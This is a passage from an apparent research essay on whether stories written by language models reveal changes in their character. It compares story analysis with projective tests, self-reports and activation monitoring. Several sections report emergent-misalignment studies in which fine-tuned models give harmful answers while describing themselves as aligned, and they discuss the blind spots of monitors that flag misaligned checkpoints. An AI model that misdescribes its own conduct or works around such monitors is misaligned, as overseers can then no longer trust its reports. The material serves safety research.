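For training stages, there is strong evidence for the first link, that the stories of two versions differ on some narrative feature. Post-training changes a model's fiction substantially. The differences also look far larger than noise, which is the second link, although Li and colleagues didn't run a null test. They could easily run one by comparing some of the continuations of each opening with the others from the same checkpoint.

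However, turning a base model into an assistant is a much bigger change than most updates. The closest step to a modest update in their data is from preference optimisation to reinforcement learning. Over that step, conflict in the *New Yorker* continuations fell from 8.4% (95% confidence interval 8.2% to 8.5%) to 7.7% (7.5% to 7.8%), so a design of this size can detect a change of less than one percentage point. The rates for the other two sources also fell, by about half a point each, but their confidence intervals overlap.

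The evidence for released versions is much weaker. Hamilton found a difference that is probably real but didn't measure it against noise. The notebooks show that releases can be told apart by their writing, but not that their fiction differs. A new release may also have a different base model, so even a clear difference between its stories and its predecessor's couldn't be attributed to post-training alone.

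### Less conflict: character or writing habit?

A fall in conflict is one of the few measured changes in fiction with an obvious counterpart in model character, since developers generally want assistants to stay calm and polite. If training a model to be less confrontational with users also made its fictional characters less angry, the stories would reflect a change in the model's own character. But the model might have learned only that good fiction is restrained, and treat users as before. A single cause, such as raters preferring milder text of every kind, could also change both the fiction and the model's behavior toward users.

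Fear and sadness didn't fall. In the final checkpoint's *New Yorker* continuations, fear and nervousness made up 10.3% of sentences, compared with 8.0% in the human ones, and sadness and loss made up 10.9%, compared with 8.6%. So the model hadn't become cheerful or stopped writing about distress. A less confrontational character could explain the drop in anger and disapproval, but there is no obvious reason why a polite assistant would write characters who are less surprised or curious. Together with the more even jumps and the narrower style, the drop in surprise and curiosity looks more like a change in how the model writes than a change in its character.

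Nik Khah and Bahreini show that a model's writing can change while a related preference hardly changes. They had every checkpoint judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. If training had given the models a general preference for predictable prose, later checkpoints should have favoured the more predictable story more strongly than their base models did. When asked which story was "better", no trained checkpoint's preference shifted that way by as much as one percentage point. Because the study used only 10 prompts, it can't rule out a shift of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The study doesn't measure anger or agreeableness, but it gives a reason not to treat a change in a model's prose as a change in everything the model does.

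One way to distinguish between the explanations is to check whether characters quarrel less. Readers who don't know which checkpoint wrote each story could record disputes, threats and refusals, regardless of tone. If the final checkpoint's characters quarrel as often as the base model's but in calmer language, the change is mainly in style.

As a second test, researchers with enough computing power could remove the stories from OLMo 3's post-training data and train the base model again. If the new model's stories still had less conflict than the base model's, it couldn't have learned this from the removed stories. That would make a general change more likely, though the calm prose in the rest of the data could still have shaped its style. If conflict stayed near the base model's level, the removed stories probably caused the original drop, and the developer would have little reason to see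 it as a change in character.

The third question is whether the amount of conflict in a model's stories tracks how readily it confronts people outside them. Researchers could have the same checkpoints respond to users who are plainly wrong, or assess bad work, and record how often they object. If both measures fell over four checkpoints, that would be weak evidence of a link, since many things change during training. A stage at which only one of them changed would be more informative.

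Released models allow a sharper version of this test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), successive Claude Opus releases reviewed the same 24 papers. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions shifted a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between these two versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. If angry characters and harsh reviews come from the same disposition, Opus 5.5 should write fiction with noticeably more conflict than Opus 4.6. A single pair of versions would have an even chance of matching this prediction by luck, so it needs testing on many pairs, including some in which the newer model is the more lenient reviewer.

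## Whether fiction reveals a model's dispositions

The developer can predict that a harsher reviewer will write angrier characters only by assuming that a writer's fiction reveals something about the writer. This assumption is often wrong for people, and a language model can play far more parts than a novelist can.

### Author, implied author, narrator and character

An author can create a murderous character without being a murderer. Narratologists, who study how stories work, therefore distinguish the real author from the figures inside the text who convey the story, according to the *Author* entry in the living handbook of narratology. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the critic Wayne Booth proposed another figure, the "implied author," which is the picture of the writer that readers infer from a story, including the values that seem to lie behind it. Booth calls this figure "the sum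 of his own choices" in a passage quoted by Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal.

Suppose an apprentice in a story, Mara, boasts that she never takes advice. The narrator, an old friend, admires her for it. But whenever she ignores a warning, a clock breaks, and in the end she loses the workshop. Most readers would conclude that the implied author thinks Mara should have listened. The real author may reject advice just as Mara does, and may have written the story for a magazine that publishes stories with morals.

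The developer can infer what the implied author is like by scoring both what Mara does and how the plot treats her. It is harder to infer from this what the real author, the model, is like.

### A performer with no fixed part

Inferring dispositions from fiction looks even harder for a language model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to "a performer in improvisational theatre" who has not settled on a part in advance. At any point in a conversation, many characters would fit the text so far, and the model's probabilities cover what all of them might say next. Each sampled token makes some of those characters more likely and others less likely. If a story happens to open with "The captain had hanged men for less", a cruel narrator becomes more probable, regardless of how the model treats its users.

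On this account, one story shows little more than which part the prompt and the first few draws selected. But the same account gives a reason to read thousands of stories, because the probabilities come from training. If the prompt leaves the choice open, then

share of stories with a feature = Σ (share of role k) × (rate of the feature in role k)

where the sum runs over the roles k. Say the old version writes workshop stories as a gentle moralist 80% of the time and as an ironist 20% of the time, and characters accept correction in 15% of the moralist's stories and 5% of the ironist's. The overall rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%. If the new version plays the two roles equally often, the rate falls to 10%. Neither role is the model's true self, but the mixture is a stable property of each version. A choice that a model repeats over thousands of loosely specified stories is a default,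 and post-training works by changing which outputs are probable, so defaults are exactly what it shapes.

The argument's weak point is that the mixture of roles depends on the prompt. A model asked to fix a program plays neither the moralist nor the ironist. Training could change the roles a model plays in fiction without changing its role as a coding assistant, or the reverse. The two may well change together because they use the same parameters, but the role-play account doesn't imply that they must.

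A default also shows only in what the prompt leaves open, and prompts settle a good deal. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reanalysed 51,240 of the StoryScope stories. He compared stories by different models on 213 narrative features, using the index

(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

Here D_same is the average distance between two models' stories when both had the same prompt, and D_matched is the average distance when their prompts were different but on similar subjects. The index averaged 0.41, so sharing a prompt brought the stories 41% closer. It was lowest for the handling of time (0.33) and highest for narrative perspective (0.53). For the 690 prompts that had a very close counterpart, the index fell to 0.25, though those prompts may be unusual in other ways.

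Payam also judged 420 prompt-feature pairs by hand, recording whether the prompt required the feature, strongly implied it (as a mutiny implies that someone defies authority) or left it open. An automatic filter that compared the wording of each prompt and feature matched 82% of these judgments, but only 62% of the borderline ones. The developer should therefore judge the pairs by hand for the few features that matter most.

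### Picture tests in people

Psychologists have tried to infer personality from invented stories since the 1930s, when Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT). The person tells a story about each of several ambiguous pictures, including what is happening, what led to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. Such tests are called projective because, in theory, people fill the gaps with their own motives and conflicts. One card is blank, so the person has to make up everything, much as a model does when its only prompt is "Write a story".

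Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* that the original test had no standard scoring, which made studies hard to compare. A common system today, SCORS-G, rates each story from 1 to 7 on eight scales, including how complex its characters are, how well it explains why they act as they do, how it handles aggression, and how much moral standards matter. Trained raters can apply these scales fairly consistently.

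Agreement between raters doesn't show that the test gives a consistent picture of the person. Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, acknowledge that studies of such tests mostly find inadequate internal consistency. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

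Alpha is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Researchers usually treat each picture as an item. Gruber and Kreuzpointner argue that the items should instead be the categories of content, each added up over all the pictures. In three data sets, their method generally gave higher alphas.

In their method, however, a high alpha across categories shows only that certain kinds of content tend to occur together, not that a new set of pictures would give the same person a similar score. The developer needs to know whether a new set of prompts would give the model a similar score, because a tendency that appears with one set of prompts and vanishes with another can hardly be called a disposition.

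As evidence of the SCORS-G's validity, Dzega and colleagues cite studies in which two of its scales, complexity and social understanding, correlated with intelligence tests and distinguished clinical from non-clinical groups. There is better evidence on real life stories. In one study of 1,409 people, software predicted personality scores from people's accounts of their own lives, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.40 with their actual scores. That is useful for research, but it leaves 84% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.40² = 0.84). Invented stories would probably be less informative than these descriptions of people's own lives.

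### Picture tests on models

Dzega and colleagues gave a short version of the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) to 15 models that can interpret images, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model wrote 63 stories, three for each combination of seven standard pictures and three wordings of the instructions. Four models scored the stories. On 90 stories that human experts had already rated, the four models' scores had rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 with the experts' scores and differed from them by about 0.6 points on average.

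The models' stories averaged between 6.2 and 6.4 out of 7 for social understanding, complexity and coherence of identity. The lowest averages, between 4.9 and 5.5, were for aggression, self-esteem and moral standards. Safety training may lead models to avoid hostility and moral conflict, or the models may recognise a psychological test and give respectable answers. They may also be worse at writing scenes of hostility and moral conflict. Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish avoidance from inability.

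Models' overall averages ranged from 5.1 for Llama 3.2 90B to 6.7 for GPT-5. Dzega and colleagues report that newer and larger models consistently scored higher within each family. Their figures contain exceptions (Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.0 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6.2), but the general trend is clear. It suggests that SCORS-G mostly measures writing quality rather than character. A developer who used it to compare two versions of a model would probably find that the more capable one had a "healthier" personality. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest averages in their families, were also two of the four scorers, so they may have favoured their own stories.

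An earlier study suggests that the scores depend considerably on the procedure. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) used the same scales to score stories that GPT-4o and QvQ 72B wrote about 30 TAT pictures. GPT-4o mostly scored between 3 and 5, whereas the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.9 in the study by Dzega and colleagues. The pictures and scorers differed, so both results could be right, but the gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst models in the later study. Kundu and Goswami did not test whether the scores predicted anything.

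Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, addressed another weakness, which is that models may have read about the famous tests during training. They had image generators produce new TAT-style scenes and inkblots, and added a set of unfinished sentences. The test-takers were models playing 30 assigned personas: 15 anime characters with known personality ratings, and 15 counselling clients with known levels of depression and suicide risk. A second model turned the responses into scores, and then used the scores to diagnose the persona. Wang and colleagues tried three small models in this second role and compared them with ordinary questionnaires:

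| What the test had to recover | Questionnaire | GenPT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of five personality traits, share correct | 37% | 24% to 33% | 20% |
| Four-letter Myers-Briggs type, letters wrong | 0.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 2 |
| Depression level, share correct | 13% | 20% to 40% | 25% |
| Suicide risk level, share correct | 20% | 7% to 40% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that projective tests do better on mental health and that questionnaires do better on personality. But with 15 clients, 40% accuracy on mental health is six correct answers, and random guessing would produce at least six about 15% of the time, so the data can't support a claim that either method works for mental health.

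Wang and colleagues also tested whether the results changed when the prompt described the session as a job interview or as confidential counselling. Questionnaire answers mostly stayed similar, but 71% of the changes in suicide-risk ratings in the interview, and 88% in the counselling session, made the model look healthier. Wang and colleagues consider GenPT's lack of this consistent bias an advantage. But random results would also lack a consistent bias, and on depression and suicide risk, GenPT's agreement with its own earlier results was between −0.42 and 0.05, where 0 is chance.

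The choice of scorer also mattered a great deal. Three models scored the same responses. After a simulated course of counselling, the clients' depression ratings shifted by 0.80 points on a four-level scale when Qwen3-8B did the scoring, but by 0.07 and 0.00 with the other two models. If the developer's result changes this much with the scorer, it can't yet be attributed to the model that wrote the stories.

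### Recovering an assigned personality

The clearest success in reading personality from model-written stories comes from Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*. They started with 290 people who had completed a 60-item questionnaire on six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The experiment had three steps:

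1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words, beginning "You are someone who".
2. GPT-4.1 played the person described and answered 24 questions about their life, such as its main chapters, a low point and hopes for the future. The answers came to about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only this life story and filled in the 60-item questionnaire as the person would.

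The recovered scores correlated with the real people's scores at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. When people take such a questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89. Scoring the 1,000-word description directly gave a correlation of 0.88, so turning the description into a story lost only part of the information.

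No sentence in 2.3 million words came close to repeating a questionnaire item, so the scorer wasn't simply detecting copied phrases. When other models matched each story to one of five personality descriptions with the biographical details removed, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The method also worked with ten models as writers, although less well with some, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.65).

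This experiment shows that a story can carry an assigned personality and that software can detect it. It does not show that stories expose a personality nobody assigned, which is what the developer wants to learn about. GPT-4.1 received a thousand words describing each personality it should adopt, and the scorer recovered that personality from the stories. If anything, the experiment supports the case against inferring a model's dispositions from its fiction, since one unchanged model convincingly wrote as 290 different people. On a five-point scale, scores had a standard deviation of 0.55 to 0.75 across assigned personalities, but only 0.12 to 0.19 across runs without one.

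The link to the real people's behaviour was also weak. For 248 of them, Wigler and colleagues compared ten features of the life story, such as warmth and vulnerability, with the same features in the person's recorded conversations. The average correlation was 0.18. They describe nine of the ten correlations as significant after correcting for multiple tests, but only five of their published p-values meet the corrected threshold. The descriptions also included biographical facts from those conversations, which may account for some of the correlation.

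### Life stories without an assigned personality

A small side experiment is closer to what the developer needs. Wigler and colleagues had three models tell a life story with no personality assigned, and separately had them fill in the questionnaire about themselves. These are the results for the two models with a complete set of figures, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Average person | Gemini 3 Flash, questionnaire | Gemini 3 Flash, life story | Grok 4.1 Fast, questionnaire | Grok 4.1 Fast, life story |
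|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Emotionality | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Openness | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both methods show the honest, diligent and unemotional manner that developers train into assistants, so the stories seem to reflect a default. The two models' stories also differ in emotionality by 0.6, about 2.4 times the expected standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

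But the questionnaire and the stories give different estimates of how strong the default is, and nothing in the experiment shows which is closer to how the models behave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all the stories, and its own picture of a typical narrator may have affected the scores. Wigler and colleagues treat these scores as partly a measure of what a scorer assumes when it has no evidence. Having several scorers rate human-written and model-written life stories together, without telling them which is which, would help separate the writer's default from the scorer's.

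### A detectable difference may have nothing to do with values

Psychologists use several criteria to judge whether a score measures what its name suggests. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't merely track something else, such as intelligence or writing style. It has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour.

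Without discriminant validity, a developer can easily mistake a successful detector for a measure of character. StoryScope classifiers identified a story's source from its raw text more than 99% of the time, but this didn't require understanding the story. Russell and colleagues got that result even with 144 simple measures, such as short sequences of letters and readability scores. A classifier that separated two versions of the developer's model by their use of commas would prove that something had changed, but not that the new version had different values.

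Giving a feature a meaningful name doesn't solve the problem. Payam points out that StoryScope's features indicate literary concepts but don't capture them completely. This is even more true of a feature called "accepts correction", which has to represent both a literary concept and a model's tendency.

In the life-story experiment, the assigned personalities were reflected fairly well in the content of the stories but hardly at all in their form. Vulnerability in the story correlated with the assigned emotionality at 0.74, and warmth with agreeableness at 0.58, while sentence length and paragraph structure had almost no correlation with any trait. The developer would want to see the same pattern after a change in training.

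### Models that act harmfully and describe themselves as aligned

A finding about self-description gives a reason to doubt that stories about AI are the best place to look for a model's dispositions, even though the model is writing about something like itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on each of six kinds of harmful data. They then asked each resulting model 350 questions, on topics such as discrimination and dangerous activities, and collected ten answers to each. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned (safe and responsible) and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

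| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All six models behaved badly, but three described themselves accordingly, while the other three chose the aligned description every time. Those three also often failed to pick out their own harmful answers. When asked which of two answers was its own, the model trained on insecure code chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful. The split between the two groups was less extreme but still clear in Llama 3.1 70B, where the models corresponding to the second group chose the aligned description 86% to 99% of the time.

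Self-description did reveal some change when the three Qwen models rated themselves on a scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1). They scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Asking them to choose between two descriptions had missed this change, which is a reason for the developer to score stories on scales where possible.

Nobody seems to have asked these models for fiction. If a story about an AI draws on the same material as the model's description of itself, a model could write about loyal, honest machines while giving dangerous legal advice. The risk is greatest for prompts such as the request to the AI Sydney for a fable about "your situation". Stories about apprentices and ship's captains might avoid this problem, or they might introduce a different one.

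A good experiment would be to have the six models and the original Qwen each write several thousand stories about AI characters and several thousand with only human ones. If stories reflect how a model behaves, all six should differ from the original in how their characters treat people. If stories reflect how a model describes itself, only the three that call themselves misaligned should differ. The result might well differ between the two kinds of story, and the developer would then know which kind to collect.

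### What a valid measure has to do

A story measure of disposition should respond when the disposition changes, stay put when only the style changes, and predict what the model does outside fiction. The developer can test the first two by changing a model on purpose, as in Kaplan's fine-tuning at known doses. Say there are two story measures, one for accepting correction and one for flattery. After each kind of training, the results should look like this:

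| What the training changes | Story score for accepting correction | Story score for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts correction more readily | Rises | Stays the same |
| The model flatters users more | Stays the same | Rises |
| The model writes plainer prose | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Nothing relevant (ordinary examples, same amount) | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The training examples must not contain fiction, or the model could learn the new endings directly. The developer also has to confirm with ordinary tests that each kind of training had only its intended effect. For example, training on plain prose might accidentally make a model blunter with users, and then a change in its stories would correctly indicate a change in its character.

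To define "stays the same", the developer can decide beforehand that a change of up to 3 percentage points is too small to matter, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that range. An easier check on style is to have a model reword finished stories, as Russell and colleagues did, and score them again. This tests only the scorer, because rewording can't show how training on style would affect the plots a model writes.

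To test prediction, the developer needs many pairs of versions, a story score for each, and a record of how each version behaved on real tasks. For accepting correction, that could be how often a coding agent stops when its operator tells it to. The number of pairs depends on how strong the relationship is. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, a standard approximation gives

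n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. A correlation of 0.75 would take about 12 pairs. One of 0.40, as in the human life stories, would take about 47, and one of 0.18 more than 200. No company has released that many versions of one model, so most of the pairs would have to be training checkpoints or purpose-made fine-tunes. Versions that share most of their training are also not independent, which raises the numbers further. And the stories should predict conduct better than a short list of direct questions does, or there is little point in collecting them.

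Ordinary conversations can serve as a comparison because they fall between fiction and conduct. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment rather than facts. A Claude model then listed the values that each of Claude's responses expressed or implied. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The model identified 3,307 values in total, and human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

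Many of the values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events. Claude echoed the user's stated values in 20.1% of the exchanges where it supported the user and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least between tasks. These are the virtues of a good assistant, and they have no obvious counterpart in, for example, a story about a lighthouse keeper. Fiction may therefore be better suited to studying values that come up in particular situations, such as mercy or respect for authority.

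To use this method as a check, the developer could give both versions the same set of realistic requests, label the values in their replies, and see whether the values that became more common in the replies also became more common in the stories. The developer would have to exclude requests for fiction, which the original data includes. Even a close match wouldn't show that the stories predict conduct. The reviewers confirmed that a reply expressed a value, not that the value guided the model, and the models that chose the aligned description show how much a model's words can differ from its behaviour. Huang and colleagues also note that their approach needs a large amount of real usage, so a developer can't apply it to a model before release. The developer can generate stories before then, so a story score that reliably predicted changes in expressed values would give a warning early enough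 to act on.

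## Comparison with measurements of internal activations

Labelling the values in a model's replies still depends on what the model writes. A developer with access to the model's parameters can also record its activations and check whether they changed along with the stories.

### How to read a trait from activations

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. Finding the direction for a trait and using it takes four steps:

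1. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, usually by instructing the model to behave in each way.
2. Average the activations at one layer over each group, to get h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1: d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.
4. Project later activations h onto this direction: s = h · d. This means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in d and adding up the products.

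The drift in the reading is Δs = s(new) − s(old), with both versions processing the same prompts.

Suppose a layer computed only two numbers. When the model accepts correction they average (4, 3), and when it rejects correction they average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). The developer then records the average activations of the old version and two candidate replacements on neutral prompts:

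| Version | Average activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| Candidate A | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Candidate B | (6, −2) | 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.0 |

Candidate A has moved one unit away from accepting correction. Candidate B has moved five units, but at right angles to that direction, so its reading is the same as the old version's.

Later studies build on persona vectors, a form of this method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the extraction starts from an ordinary description of a trait and is otherwise automatic. Researchers can use the same vector to monitor a trait or change it. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This technique,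 called steering, helps show that a direction influences behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model little enough that a direction found in its activations still applies, but there is no reason to expect separately pretrained models to use the same coordinates. If the replacement model is built on a new base model, the developer has to find the directions again, and the two versions' readings are no longer on the same scale.

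### Monitoring seven traits during training

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such readings reveal harmful training. They found directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

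They then fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets, some harmful and some harmless. Every ten training steps, they took the seven readings on 115 neutral prompts. For each model, they used four of the datasets to train a program that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the readings. On 468 checkpoints from the other three datasets, it had to flag those with a rate above 6%:

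| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the original traits with seven other concepts, including humour, warmth, formality and creativity, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, not much better than the 43.9% it missed with random directions. These concepts are close to what a reader notices in a story's style, so the result is another reason not to treat a change in style as a sign of a change in character.

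The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the answers crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It also needs calibration for each setting. It missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until it was recalibrated, after which it missed 16.4%.

The seven directions overlap, and a single combination of them accounts for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs, so each reading reflects more than the trait it is named after. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the readings as a joint profile. A fall in the corrigibility reading alone therefore wouldn't establish that a model accepts correction less readily, and neither would a fall in the number of obedient apprentices in its stories.

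### Features that resemble fictional characters

Researchers can also find directions automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The names can be wrong, as topic labels can, but researchers can check them by steering the model with the feature, which they can't do with a topic model.

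In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation increased most on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", activates most on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

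Five of the ten features concern fiction or narration, including "conflict in fiction" and "sarcasm in fiction". A model may therefore use some of the same internal features to write a villain and to behave like one. This gives the link between fiction and conduct some basis in the model's internals, and it suggests that misaligned models might write stories with more conflict. But a high "toxic persona" reading while a model writes a murderer's speech may reflect only the murderer's character and not the model's.

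The feature's activation can change before the model's behaviour does. When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the activation had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples contained bad health advice, or when 75% contained insecure code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this work to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they compared a copy trained on harmful advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes common to both. In the harmful copies, features for role-play, sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions were more active, while features for refusal, empathetic language and being an assistant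 were less active.

About 20% of the 126 selected features produced misaligned answers when used for steering, but how much a feature's activation had risen did not predict how well steering with it worked. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. A developer who looks only at the largest internal changes could therefore miss the one that affects the model's behavior.

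Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the texts that most strongly activate 23 of the influential features. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation, and some came from fan sites about fictional characters. Fine-tuning on each feature's top 1,000 pages raised that feature's activation for 21 of the 23. But in a fuller test of three features, training on human-written pages produced few misaligned answers, and the models often became incoherent. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, with little incoherence. So training on text about villains can change a model's activations without making the assistant give many misaligned answers.

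### The Assistant Axis and what writing does to it

All these readings can be compared only if the model is in a similar state each time one is taken. Asking for fiction may change that state, because the model then writes in someone else's voice.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from its usual assistant manner. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five instructions per role. The axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average across the roles. The evaluator, reviewer and consultant roles lie near the assistant end, and the ghost, bard and trickster roles near the other. Steering the models slightly away from the assistant end made them more willing to adopt other identities, and stronger steering made Llama and Gemma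 write mystical, theatrical prose.

Researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas to see which conversations move a model along the axis. Apart from slight drift, models stayed in the assistant range when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

The result for writing conversations may not hold for a story corpus, because those conversations mixed editing with creative requests, and a story corpus consists entirely of creative requests. Lu and colleagues also sorted individual messages by where the next reply landed on the axis. Requests to edit or refine a text kept the model near the assistant end, but requests for a specific authorial voice, such as a "rougher, more ironic" one, moved it away. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the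 variation in the next reply's position, so even a single story prompt could have a large effect. Nobody seems to have measured positions on the axis across thousands of complete stories.

Across 2,750 combinations of role and question, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). Distance is not bad in itself, though. Angels and demons are about equally far away, but a model playing a demon answers harmful questions more often.

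If writing fiction puts both versions of a model in the same storytelling state, their stories may show how that state changed but miss a change in the assistant. Stories may also show a tendency that training suppressed only in the assistant's usual state. The developer could test for these effects by sorting stories by their position on the axis. If differences between versions appear only in stories far from the assistant end, they are weak evidence about how the assistant treats users.

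A story's words also affect activation readings, even when the model didn't write them. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses this effect to build directions for 23 emotions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each emotion without naming it, and Llama 3.1 8B processed them. The direction for an emotion is Llama's average activation on that emotion's stories minus the average across all 23 emotions. These directions reflect the content of the stories, which Llama's own dispositions did not influence.

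To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, the developer can run both sets of stories through both versions. These are invented readings for defiance:

| | Old version's stories | New version's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Old version processes them | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| New version processes them | 2.1 | 2.7 |

If each version processed only its own stories, the reading would seem to rise by 0.7. But the old version's reading rises by 0.6 when it processes the new stories, so 0.6 of the increase comes from the text and only 0.1 from the change in the model. The 0.6 adds little information beyond the stories themselves, so treating it as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. Readings taken on neutral prompts, before the model writes anything, avoid this problem.

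### Kaplan's comparison of answers and activations

Kaplan's experiment shows how far a model's answers and activations can diverge. Besides asking the fine-tuned Qwen models about self-interest, Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' published code to take internal readings from them. The table expresses the power-seeking reading as a percentage of its shift at 100% harmful advice, and the answers as a percentage of the 42.9-point fall at 100% with reasoning off:

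| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Answers, reasoning off | 11% | 35% | 71% | 84% | 100% |
| Answers, reasoning on | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% | 28% |

At the 75% dose, the 30-point drop that appeared only with reasoning off was 71% of the full drop, and the internal reading had also moved 71% of its full shift. The exact match is partly luck, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed on this reading by 16% of the full shift. The similar rise in both measures across the doses is better evidence that they move together. Answers and activations also moved together in Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

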